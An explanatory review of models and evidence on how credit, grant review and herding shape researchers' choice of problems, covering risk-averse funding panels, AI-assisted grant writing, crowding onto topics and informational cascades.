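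### Which laboratories train the next generation

A field could also become more conservative without anyone deciding to take fewer risks. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) models laboratories whose attitude to risk never changes. The mix of laboratories changes because only some produce students who go on to found their own.

The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. In every round, each laboratory attempts a project. Conservative ones succeed 80 percent of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking ones earn more per success, but their success rates vary widely and many never succeed. The program then draws a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It draws a second sample, and a student from the laboratory with the most accumulated credit in that sample opens a new laboratory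 of the same type. O'Connor ran each version 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

In one version of the model, risk-taking laboratories took over as often as conservative ones, even though they earned less credit on average, about 0.5 units a round compared with 0.8. A risky success was worth 10 units, and the best possible risk-taking laboratory succeeded 18 percent of the time, so it earned 1.8 units a round, more than twice the conservative figure. Only laboratories near the top placed their students, so it hardly mattered that about a third of risk-taking laboratories could never succeed.

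When O'Connor made competition fiercer in the model, by enlarging the samples so that a laboratory had to beat more rivals to place a student, risk-takers took over more often. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested the opposite, that severe competition for jobs makes science more conservative. Both could be right, since competition might make individual researchers more cautious while also giving the few risk-takers who succeed more influence over the next generation of researchers. O'Connor also warns that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish their own work quickly, which may favour dependable projects.

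Risk-takers can lose their advantage if their success is hard to pass on to students. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein can't be expected to repeat his successes. Suppose a risky success is worth 7 units. The best risk-taking laboratory then earns about 1.26 units a round. A student who inherits its success rate will earn the same, but one who has to start with a new risky idea will average only 0.36, less than half of what a conservative laboratory earns. In O'Connor's simulations with risky success valued at this level, conservative science tended to win when students rarely inherited their adviser's success rate, and risk-takers won more often as inheritance became more likely.

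The risk-takers' advantage depends on the assumption that only the most successful laboratories place students, so it would shrink in a field that also hired from middling ones. The conservative result depends on how hard it is to teach someone to succeed at risky work. O'Connor offers the model as a possible explanation and does not test it on data about real laboratories. Oddly, when success can be inherited in the model, the risk-taking laboratories that spread are those with comparatively high success rates, so "risky" science becomes less risky on average as the simulation goes on.

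### Why a panel might prefer the safe proposal

Both models deal with rewards for finished work, but many researchers need a grant before they can begin, and a panel has to judge a project that may fail. Franzoni and colleagues use the career of the biochemist Katalin Karikó to show how that judgment can go wrong. Karikó worked on synthetic messenger RNA, the basis of two of the first Covid-19 vaccines. She submitted more than 20 grant applications and repeatedly failed to win funding, and the University of Pennsylvania eventually removed her from her faculty position. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman published a way to stop the immune system from reacting to the molecule. When she applied again in 2007, reviewers still complained of insufficient preliminary data and commented that the experiments in one section would very likely not work. The 2005 paper took ten years to reach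 its first 500 citations.

Franzoni and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from this case. Panels may have rejected the early applications out of timidity, but they may also have done so because nobody had yet solved the problem of the immune reaction. We also can't infer from one celebrated success how many equally determined applicants were wrong.

There are several hypotheses about why panels and agencies might avoid risk. Panel members may worry that a programme will lose its budget if its researchers find nothing, so they ask for preliminary results. Someone must then do part of the risky work before the grant arrives. Agencies also usually rank proposals one at a time. If they considered the whole portfolio, as an investor would, they could accept more risk in each project. Many panels cover a single discipline, although the readers of highly novel work tend to be in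 other fields.

Applicants may also censor themselves. When the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke looked into why it was funding less of its most basic research, it found that the money researchers requested for such work had fallen by 21 percent. Researchers may similarly stop proposing risky projects that they expect a panel to reject, though basic research and risky research aren't the same.

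Averaging reviewers' scores may also put risky proposals at a disadvantage. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that agencies typically take a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose three reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, and give a risky one 10, 9 and 1. The risky proposal averages 6.7 and loses, even though two of the three reviewers rated it well above the safe one.

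### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues assigned grant proposals to reviewers so that reviewers couldn't pick the ones they liked. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keywords that were new. More novel proposals got lower scores, and the effect came from the most novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misjudge ideas beyond what they know and so undervalue them. But the most novel proposals may also have been weaker on average, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

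The European Research Council was founded in 2007 to fund "high gain/high risk" research. But as Franzoni and colleagues report, Veugelers, Stephan and Wang found in 2021 that applicants for its early-career grants were less likely to succeed if they had a history of highly novel publications. Most of the penalty came in the first stage of selection, when panel members read a short summary and a CV. The average panel member had 137 proposals to look at in each round, so many members may have relied on citation counts and journal rankings, which tend to undervalue novel papers in the first few years after publication.

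This is some of the better evidence that citation incentives, and not just caution, work against unusual research, but it is indirect because the study didn't record what panel members looked at. Veugelers and colleagues also found that junior applicants who failed in the second stage were less likely than successful ones to produce novel papers afterwards. The unsuccessful applicants may have learned to avoid risk, or they may have lacked the money for riskier work.

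### Riskier grants and the chance of renewal

Novelty and risk are different, and a panel can like one and dislike the other. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) illustrates this with the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea was new and most doctors didn't believe it, but the experiment was fairly simple. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours grow blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists built on it for over a decade. By then, the topic may no longer have counted as novel, though it was still risky.

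Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renewed R01 grants, its main grants for independent laboratories, when they ran out. Their data covered more than 100,000 funding periods from 1980 to 2015, and NIH renewed the grant about 45 percent of the time. They measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, and controlled for the investigator's age, past citations and past funding, and for the institution, panel and year.

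| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of subject terms that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
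| Standing out | Combinations of terms absent from other funded proposals in the same area and year | 4.0 points lower |

The four measures all gave results in the same direction, although they are only weakly related to one another. The penalty changed little over the period. It was about as large for investigators who had proposed changing direction in their original NIH application and won the grant on that basis.

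Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge weaknesses in their measures. They infer the risk of the next project from the results of the last one. They leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the boldest failures. They also can't distinguish investigators whom NIH turned down from those who never applied for renewal. They therefore describe their results as correlations and do not claim that risk-taking caused NIH to refuse renewal.

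The extreme-outcomes measure is especially hard to interpret. A grant that produced one celebrated paper and one ignored paper may have funded a gamble that partly failed, or some careless work. Panel members have the same difficulty telling these apart that Gross and Bergstrom describe, so withholding the renewal may be reasonable.

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty for risk is probably larger than it should be, because it is larger for new investigators and tends to be larger for more novel research. Panels know least about what these projects might be worth, so there is more to gain from letting them continue. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that when NIH did renew riskier grants, later patents generally cited the resulting papers more often. This could mean that risky grants were held to a higher standard. The patent evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because if risky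 grants vary more in quality, those that pass would be better on average even if the standard were the same for all.

NIH was also *more* likely to renew a grant whose papers combined subject terms that had only recently appeared together anywhere in biomedicine. This reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk. Boudreau and colleagues had found that reviewers penalized novelty, using a broadly similar measure, but those reviewers were scoring plans. A renewal panel can see what the investigator has already published, and an unusual idea that has produced results is much less risky than an untested one.

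### Proposals written with AI

Large language models such as ChatGPT have recently given applicants an easy way to make a proposal resemble those that have already won funding. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied the use of these models in applications to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones, from two large American universities, and added about 131,000 public summaries of funded grants. They estimated how much of each summary a model had written or revised by measuring the frequency of words that such models use unusually often. To measure how distinctive a project was, they used software to convert text into positions in an abstract space, then calculated the project's average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous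 year.

They then compared each researcher's proposals with the same researcher's other proposals, so the results don't simply reflect differences between people who use AI and people who don't. Summaries with more signs of AI use were closer to recently funded work at both agencies. Moving from light to heavy use (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered a funded project's rank for distinctiveness by about 5 places in 100 at NSF and about 4 at NIH.

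The same increase in AI use was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of winning NIH funding. Funded NIH projects with heavier AI use also produced about 5 percent more papers, but not clearly more papers among the most-cited 5 percent of their field. At NSF, AI use made no detectable difference to funding or the number of papers.

The study doesn't show that NIH reviewers prefer conventional proposals. Qian and colleagues linked success to the use of AI, not to a lack of distinctiveness. At the NSF, heavier AI use brought proposals closer to earlier awards without helping them win, which counts against a simple connection between conventionality and success. Plainer writing is also an unlikely explanation, because summaries with more AI involvement were harder to read by a standard measure. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026),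 Qian says the team can only speculate about the reason. One possibility he raises is that NIH reviewers favour incremental projects that will reliably yield several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that template.

The fall in distinctiveness is also modest, and some of it may be only in the wording. Two researchers planning different experiments may describe them in similar phrases if they use the same chatbot. If the ideas themselves are converging, that could happen without researchers copying each other or thinking about citations.

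### Journals judge finished work

Journals seem more receptive to novelty than most of these panels. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that peer review at journals favoured novel manuscripts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that expert reviewers generally dislike new ideas. Their result does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that highly novel papers appear in journals with lower impact factors, since that may partly reflect where researchers choose to submit.

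The difference may come from when the review takes place. A journal's reviewers see a finished study, so they don't have to worry that the experiment will fail. In a 2021 paper, Gross and Bergstrom argued that reviewing finished work encourages high-risk research, while reviewing proposals discourages it. The results from Harvard and from NIH renewals fit this explanation. The European Research Council results fit it less well, because panels marked applicants down for novel work that was already published, though they had little time to read it at the first stage.

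A journal's taste for novelty also helps only those researchers whose projects produce a manuscript.

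## How credit draws too many researchers to one problem

The credit a researcher gets from a project depends on who else is working on the same problem. A chemist who could solve it in two years gets little credit if a rival solves it in one. That should push some researchers towards less popular problems, and some philosophers have argued that personal ambition spreads researchers out better than a pure love of truth would. This argument works fairly well for prizes but less well for citations, because a researcher's rivals are also the people most likely to cite that researcher's work.

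### Twenty chemists and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave any one chemist the better chance, so all of them used X-rays. Unluckily, only model-building would have worked. Each chemist had chosen sensibly, but the community had made a bad bet by leaving no one to build models.

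Kitcher describes each method by a *return function*, p(n), which is the chance that the method gives the answer if n people use it. The chance rises with n towards a ceiling. If there are N chemists and the two methods never both succeed, the community should choose n to maximise

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n)

Suppose the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If n chemists use X-rays and the method succeeds with probability p₁(n), each of them wins with probability p₁(n)/n. As more people take up X-rays, each one's chance shrinks, until model-building offers a better chance. If a few people are enough to bring each method close to its maximum probability of success, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to those two maximums.

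Suppose, for example, that 20 chemists seeking credit are trying to find a structure, and that the chance of success can reach at most 50 percent with X-rays and 40 percent with models. Then 11 would use X-rays and 9 would build models. If each method's chance of success rises quickly enough as people join, the group has about an 89 percent chance of finding the structure, which is very close to the best possible. The truth-lovers would all use X-rays and have a 50 percent chance.

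In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens makes a related case for the *priority rule*, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Someone who takes up a problem that many others are already working on will probably not solve it first, and so has a reason to work on something else. Strevens argues that the rule suits problems on which a second success adds little. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he considers how the rule might still leave one research programme with far too many people. He calls this herding, though it is crowding in the sense used above.

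Kitcher found one case in which ambition fails to spread researchers across methods. Some methods achieve little until a critical mass of people have built the tools. Suppose that each method now needs ten people to reach its ceiling, and that the first few make slow progress. If all 20 chemists start on X-rays, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model building alone would have about a 1.1 percent chance, so nobody leaves, and the prize-seekers all stay on one method, as the truth-lovers did. If three left together, each would have a 2.9 percent chance, and others would then gain by following. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may help a field out of this situation.

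### Two researchers and two problems

Even without a critical mass, sharing credit can put too many people on one problem. Kleinberg and Oren (2011) model this as a game in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*. Each researcher picks one problem and has some chance of solving it. Those who solve a problem equally split an amount of credit set by its importance. The community's output is the expected total importance of the problems that at least one person solves, so a second solution adds nothing.

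Suppose two researchers each choose between problem A, worth 9, and problem B, worth 6. Each has a 50 percent chance of solving whichever one they choose.

| Choices | Expected credit for each researcher | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 3.375 | 6.75 |
| One on each | 4.5 on A, 3 on B | 7.5 |
| Both on B | 2.25 | 4.5 |

If both work on A, at least one of them solves it 75 percent of the time. The expected value is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, or 3.375 each. Neither wants to move to B, which would bring only 3. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by switching alone. But the community would get 7.5 if one of them switched.

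The second researcher on A raises the community's output by only 2.25, from 4.5 to 6.75, but expects 3.375 in credit. The extra 1.125 comes out of the first researcher's expected credit. Giving all the credit to whoever finishes first would not help if the two are equally fast, because each would still expect 3.375.

Raising the credit for B by more than 12.5 percent, to above 6.75, would fix the problem, because a lone researcher on B would then expect more than 3.375. An unfair split would also work. If the more famous researcher gets all the credit when both solve A, the less famous one earns credit on A only when the other fails. The less famous researcher's expected credit on A is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25, which makes B the better choice. Sociologists call the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share of credit the *Matthew effect*. Kleinberg and Oren show that favouring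 some problems or some people can lead self-interested researchers to the best allocation. However, whoever sets the rewards must know how important and how difficult each problem is.

In this example, splitting the credit equally leaves the community's output 10 percent below the maximum possible. Kleinberg and Oren prove that the loss in their model never exceeds half of the maximum.

Fear of being scooped, meaning that someone else solves the problem first, may reduce this crowding. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) add a penalty for being scooped in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a university course report. In the example, one researcher would move to B if the penalty for being scooped on A exceeded about 8 percent of A's value. Carmon and colleagues prove that, for equally able researchers, a suitable penalty raises the guaranteed minimum from half to two-thirds of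 the best possible output.

### Why citations attract a crowd

Unlike a prize, citations can go to more than one paper. Carmon and colleagues point out that when two groups publish similar results at about the same time, later papers often cite both, so neither group loses half its citations. If the two researchers on A didn't have to split any credit, each would expect 4.5, and the credit for B would have to rise by 50 percent to draw one of them away.

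In a larger community the waste could be huge. Imagine ten researchers and ten problems that any of them could certainly solve. Nine problems are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 1.01. If credit isn't split, all ten researchers pick the tenth problem and produce a total of 1.01, when they could have produced 10.01 by each solving a different one. Carmon and colleagues show that nearly the same thing can happen even if researchers who share a discovery each lose a tenth of the credit.

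More people on a topic means more rivals, but also more papers that might cite yours, including for a method or a partial result. If this *audience effect* gives each researcher 1 extra unit of credit (an invented figure) for every other researcher on the same problem, whether or not anyone solves it, two researchers on A each expect 3.375 + 1 = 4.375. A lone researcher on B gets no extra credit, so the credit for B would have to exceed 8.75 for B to be the better choice. That is an increase of about 46 percent, compared with 12.5 percent without the audience effect. If only researchers who solved the problem received the extra unit, the required increase would be 29 percent.

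The difference grows as more people arrive.

| Researchers on A | Credit for each, if they only split it | Credit for each, with the audience effect | What the last arrival adds to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 4.38 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 4.63 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 5.11 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 5.74 | 0.28 |

If researchers only split the credit, a third one would choose B, which is worth 3 to anyone working on it alone. With the audience effect, A becomes more attractive from the third arrival on, while each new researcher adds less to what the community learns. In practice, the benefit can't keep growing at this rate, because reference lists are too short to include every paper on a large topic.

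Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, gives a more careful model of the same effect. The model has two topics, and later papers cite only earlier ones on the same topic. Half the researchers choose the topic where their work would be most valuable, and half choose the topic where they expect the most citations. In one example, two-thirds of researchers are better suited to the more popular topic, so two-thirds should work on it, but in equilibrium three-quarters do.

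This happens because the distortion reinforces itself. If everyone chose by value, the popular topic would have twice the audience of the other, so a citation-seeker would choose the less popular topic only if their paper on it would be more than twice as valuable. Some researchers therefore switch to the popular topic, which makes the audiences still more unequal. When the switching stops, a paper on the less popular topic has to be more than three times as valuable, and half of the citation-seekers who were better suited to that topic have abandoned it.

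Olszewski also finds that researchers may move to a topic before there is anything new to work on. Once they expect a breakthrough, they have a reason to publish early and collect citations from those who arrive later. This early rush can be larger than the one when the breakthrough comes.

The model assumes that employers compare citation counts without adjusting for topic. If they could compare each researcher only with others on the same topic, a larger audience would bring no advantage. Olszewski thinks employers can do this to some extent, but that classifying topics very finely would be impractical.

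### How a field opens, fills and empties

Olszewski's topics never run out of good questions. In *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2007), they do, and researchers can also open new fields. The value of a paper to its author is

ω − β ln(n/n₀) + θ ln(n′/n)

Here ω is the field's potential, n₀ is its stock of papers when it opens, n is the stock now and n′ is the stock one period later. The first two terms are the paper's intrinsic value, which falls as the field accumulates papers, and β determines how quickly. The last term is the *citation premium*, which is large when the field is about to grow quickly, and θ determines how much researchers care about it.

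Opening a field is risky because nobody knows its potential until the first paper is finished, and that paper takes longer to write than one in an existing field. In the next period, everyone can see how good each new field is, and researchers enter the promising ones. They stop entering a field when another paper in it would be worth no more than the same time spent opening a new one.

The resulting fields can differ greatly in size. With the numbers from Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's main simulation, and no citation premium, time spent opening a field is worth 0.35. In a period when some researchers are opening new fields, a field with a potential of 1 grows from 2 units of papers to about 17.5. One with a potential of 0.5 grows only to 3.3, and nobody follows up one with a potential below 0.35. So a field that is twice as good ends up about five times as large. This isn't crowding, because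 in this model the people working on existing fields are distributed among them in the best possible way, given their total number.

The model can also produce booms. If opening one field attracts enough followers in the next period, few people are left to open others. Eventually everyone may work on existing fields until good questions become scarce and opening a new field looks attractive again.

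In Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model, a higher citation premium makes these booms less likely. The people who open a field are cited by those who follow, while the last to enter a field that is about to be abandoned get no citations. Caring about citations therefore encourages people to open fields. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul calculate an ideal premium, which is above zero because pioneers would otherwise ignore the value of their work to later generations. Too high a premium can lead to fads, in which researchers rush to open new fields because they expect many citations, and the resulting follow-up work provides them.

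Bramoullé and Saint-Paul disagree with Olszewski about whether citations help, mainly because they model latecomers differently. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul assume that once new fields have opened, nobody can work on the old ones, so a late paper in an old field is bound to be ignored. Real fields often stay large for years, and people who join late can still be cited.

Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, finds that the pursuit of citations can either keep researchers in an existing field or lead them to open new ones. All the researchers in his model have the same information, so none of them learns anything by copying, but they can still crowd into the best existing field. Suppose that a good field has three lines of follow-up work, and that a new field has a 10 percent chance of being better. A researcher who stays in the good field can expect about a third of future citations,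 while one who leaves has only a 10 percent chance of getting them all. Researchers therefore stay, even if science has a long future in which a better field would justify the search. If the good field had 20 lines of work, staying would bring only 5 percent of future citations, and researchers would keep opening new fields, possibly too many.

### When a crowd is worth having

Crowding onto a problem is efficient when one more researcher would add at least as much there as on the best alternative. This is often true of an important problem that any single team will probably fail to solve. In the example of problems A and B, if the chance of success were 10 percent instead of 50, the first researcher on A would add 0.9 to expected output, and the next three would add 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. The first researcher on B would add only 0.6, so the first four researchers should all work on A, whereas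 at 50 percent the second should already work on B.

Credit still draws too many researchers to the harder problem, but the loss is smaller. With nine researchers who split credit equally, all nine would choose A, although the community would produce the most with six on A and three on B. It loses about 6 percent of its possible output.

A crowd can also be efficient if a second success is valuable. In the original example, when both researchers try A, they both solve it a quarter of the time. If the second solution is worth 3 because it confirms the first, it adds 0.75 to output, bringing the total to 7.5, the same as with one researcher on each problem. If confirmation is worth more than 3, both should work on A. Strevens notes that two cures for the same disease can be worth more than one if they help partly different patients.

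However, credit may not encourage researchers to confirm each other's results. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because those who come second get little or no credit. It also argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of competition for credit assumes that published findings would hold up if repeated. Fifty groups working on the same topic could check each other's results, but they may all be racing to publish new ones instead.

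Some work needs many people to make progress. If Kitcher's community had only ten chemists, and each method still needed ten to reach its ceiling, splitting them five and five would give a 45 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if all ten used X-rays. Concentration also helps with software and datasets, since one group can build them and many can use them. A fault that one laboratory might overlook for years is more likely to be noticed when fifty depend on the same tool.

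Society may need the answer to a problem quickly. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models a race that scientists can join or stay out of. In its example, Alice, a renowned scholar, and Bob, a colleague with fewer resources, consider trying to decode a set of ancient symbols. Solving the problem is worth 20, and each entrant has a startup cost of 4. The time taken from other research has a total expected cost of 5, whether one or both of them work on the problem.

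If Alice works alone, the expected net gain is 20 − 5 − 4 = 11. Bob joins because he can expect to gain 1, but the total falls to 7 because the starting cost now counts twice. The expected time to an answer falls from half a unit to a third. For ancient symbols, that is probably a waste. For the cause of a new epidemic, getting the answer a sixth of a unit sooner could easily be worth more than 4. Publishing partial results doesn't always speed up such a race. Bergstrom and colleagues show that it can keep some important scientists from taking part.

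The case for many attempts at one problem depends on the attempts being independent. If ten teams each have a 10 percent chance of success and try different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that any team succeeds is at most 10 percent. Researchers who copied one another's choice of problem may well have copied the assumption too.

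## How copying other people's choices produces a crowd

In the models of credit above, researchers know how promising each problem is. In practice they have to guess, using other people's choices as part of the evidence. This is sensible, but if everyone does it, a crowd can form around a poor topic even when nobody earns more citations or prizes by joining it.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives academics who take up a "hot" topic as one example of this process. Economists now call the process an informational cascade, a name from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992).

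### A queue of researchers

Suppose a new method is equally likely to be good or bad, and researchers decide one after another whether to work on it. Each first runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not those researchers' test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

Say the method is in fact bad. The first researcher has only her own test to go on, so there is a 30 percent chance that she takes it up. The second can infer her result from her choice. If his own test is also favourable, he joins her. If it is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both take up the bad method is therefore

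0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

The third researcher sees that two people have joined. Even if her own test is unfavourable, she should still put the chance that the method is good at 57 percent, so she joins too. The fourth knows that the third would have joined whatever her test showed, so the third's choice adds no evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also joins, as does everyone after them.

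After two choosers, then, a wrong cascade has begun with probability 19.5 percent. There is a 59.5 percent chance that both reject the method, which starts a correct cascade. Otherwise they split, their choices cancel out, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the crowd eventually ends up wrong is

0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.247

or about 25 percent. That is barely better than the 30 percent error rate of a researcher who trusts her own test and ignores everyone else. If 25 researchers had shared their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 2 percent of the time. With 101 researchers, the figure drops below one in 50,000.

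In Banerjee's more extreme example, a hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and general opinion very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first, so she goes by general opinion and picks A. Everyone after her does the same. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have learned of it and gone to B, and so would the rest. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better on average if the first several people have to choose without seeing one another's choices.

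Scientists get extra credit for being first, and Banerjee finds that this can discourage copying. The bigger the bonus, the bigger the crowd has to be before a researcher abandons her own evidence and joins it, though a small bonus makes no difference.

### How little a newcomer can learn from popularity

In this model, a newcomer who finds a thousand people working on the method should put the chance that it is good at 75 percent. The figure was the same when only two people had joined, because the other 998 choices added no information. Seeing two favourable test results directly would be better evidence and would raise the figure to 84 percent.

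This also makes the crowd fragile. Suppose someone publishes an unfavourable test of the method. With these numbers, the published test needs to be right only 57 percent of the time to break the cascade, compared with 70 percent for each researcher's private test. It won't persuade everyone to leave, but a researcher whose own test was also unfavourable now has reason to stay out. People's choices then depend on their own evidence again, so others can learn from them.

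Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that other causes of conformity, unlike cascades, make a crowd harder to break up as it grows. This happens when people conform because others punish deviants, or because an activity is more rewarding when many take part. The audience effect of citations works this way because each additional researcher on a topic is another possible reader, and one disappointing result doesn't change that. If researchers stay with a topic through a run of bad news, something other than a cascade is probably keeping them there.

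A respected leader can make the crowd's judgement worse. Suppose a famous laboratory, whose tests are right 75 percent of the time, chooses first. The second group defers to it even when its own test disagrees, as does every later group, so the whole field is exactly as reliable as that one laboratory. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that every group from the third onward would be better off if the first were slightly less reliable than the rest, because the second would then rely on its own test.

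Real researchers see each other's results as well as their choices, because they publish and talk to each other. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people eventually turn away from a bad choice if everyone can see its results. But many failed projects never become papers, so a student deciding whether to work on sparse autoencoders, for example, could more easily count the people who had taken up the topic than the projects that had failed.

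The model also allows only a yes-or-no choice. A real laboratory can put one of its ten members on a method, which signals mild interest and gives others more information than a yes or no would. Banerjee notes that if people can adjust their choices finely enough, those choices can reveal everything they know, and the group then finds the truth. Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can still form under finely adjustable choices if people also choose when to act. So the 25 percent figure comes from one simple model and isn't an estimate of how often real fields go wrong.

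### Failing in company

A researcher may also copy others to protect her reputation in case she is wrong. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that company managers who worry about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, which is called *reputational herding*. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides on the model titled *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

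The model assumes that capable managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they all see part of the same truth, while incapable ones see only noise. An invented example from research illustrates the effect. Suppose half of all researchers are good judges of methods and half are poor ones, and nobody knows which they are. The good judges all draw on the same evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time. The poor judges might as well toss coins. Two researchers decide in turn whether to take up a method, and employers later find out whether it was any good. If employers take the second researcher's choice at face value, they will put the chance that she is a good judge at:

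| | Chose the same as the first researcher | Chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **Turned out right** | 65% | 53% |
| **Turned out wrong** | 46% | 13% |

In this example, two good judges never disagree, so any disagreement means that at least one of them is a poor judge. Employers initially gave her a 50 percent chance of being a good judge. That estimate falls only a little if she and the other judge are both wrong, but it falls drastically if she alone is wrong. It also rises less if she alone is right than if both are.

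Suppose the first researcher took up the method and the second has evidence against it. The method is then equally likely to be good or bad. Employers' estimate of the second researcher will average 33 percent if she follows her evidence and 56 percent if she copies the first. If employers realise that she would copy whatever her evidence, they may stop drawing conclusions from her copying, but their estimate will then be 50 percent, so copying is still better for her.

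Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that reputational herding usually doesn't require capable people to make the same mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. The first person's choice is evidence about which option will turn out right, and someone who wants to look well informed will pick the option that now seems more likely, even if her own evidence favours the other. They also showed that cascades and reputational herding can each occur without the other.

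### Private bets and public choices

Anonymous bets on whether a popular method will work could help distinguish cascades from reputational herding. A researcher in a cascade thinks the method will probably work, so she would bet her own money on it. A researcher who is protecting her reputation might bet against the method even while working on it.

The mechanisms also respond to different changes. If researchers could see one another's test results, a wrong cascade would eventually break, but they would still have a reason to avoid failing alone. Job security should weaken that reason, but it would not affect a cascade, because a professor with a permanent post and weak evidence has as much reason to learn from others as a student does.

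Reputational herding may also depend on the reputation a person already has. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models fund managers and finds conditions under which those with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor ones follow the herd. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe such managers as wanting to "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them. In a cascade, reputation would make no such difference unless people with better reputations also had better information. In science they often do, so finding that little-known researchers copy more would fit either explanation.

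Neither mechanism requires citations, but citation counts could strengthen both by making it easier to see what others find interesting and by giving employers a way to compare people.

### Do scientists go where others already are?

In 2013, Wei and colleagues found that new papers in the American Physical Society's journals were more likely to be on topics that already had many papers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics*, extended that work to three other fields. They used the subject codes attached to each paper to define topics, and measured how the number of new papers on a topic grows with its size, k, meaning the number of papers it already has:

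new papers on a topic ∝ k^α

If α is 0, size makes no difference. If α is 1, every existing paper is equally likely to lead to a new one, so a topic ten times as large gets ten times as many new papers. The exponents that Li and colleagues found imply the following:

| Field | New papers on a topic ten times as large, top journals | Other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3.9 times as many | 5.4 times as many |
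| Mathematics | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Economics | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Biomedicine | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scientists in all four fields follow large topics. The tendency is weak, however, because every figure in the table is below ten, which means that large topics grow more slowly, relative to their size, than small ones do. But the method may understate how much researchers favour active topics, because it counts all the papers a topic has accumulated, and some large topics may be nearly inactive.

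These figures also can't show whether researchers copied each other. A topic with a thousand researchers will produce many papers next year even if nobody joins it. *Knowledge and social relatedness shape research portfolio diversification* found that a large majority of the physicists it studied had published in no more than five sub-fields, so much of the output on a large topic could come from researchers already working on it. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that large topics may simply be the most valuable ones, but say no good objective measure exists to check this.

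The link to citations is weak as well. Mathematics was the only field in which the preference for large topics was generally stronger among papers with more citations. Researchers in China followed large topics more closely than those in the United States, Germany or Japan, and the exponent for Chinese mathematicians was above 1. Li and colleagues speculate that this is related to bonuses for the number of papers published, which would make it an effect of counting papers, not citations.

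The obvious person for a student to copy is their supervisor. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They divided each mentee's topics into the mentor's main topics, the mentor's secondary topics and topics the mentor had never published on. Work on the mentor's main topics accounted for the smallest share of the citation impact of mentees' careers, perhaps partly because mentees did less work on those topics than on the secondary ones.

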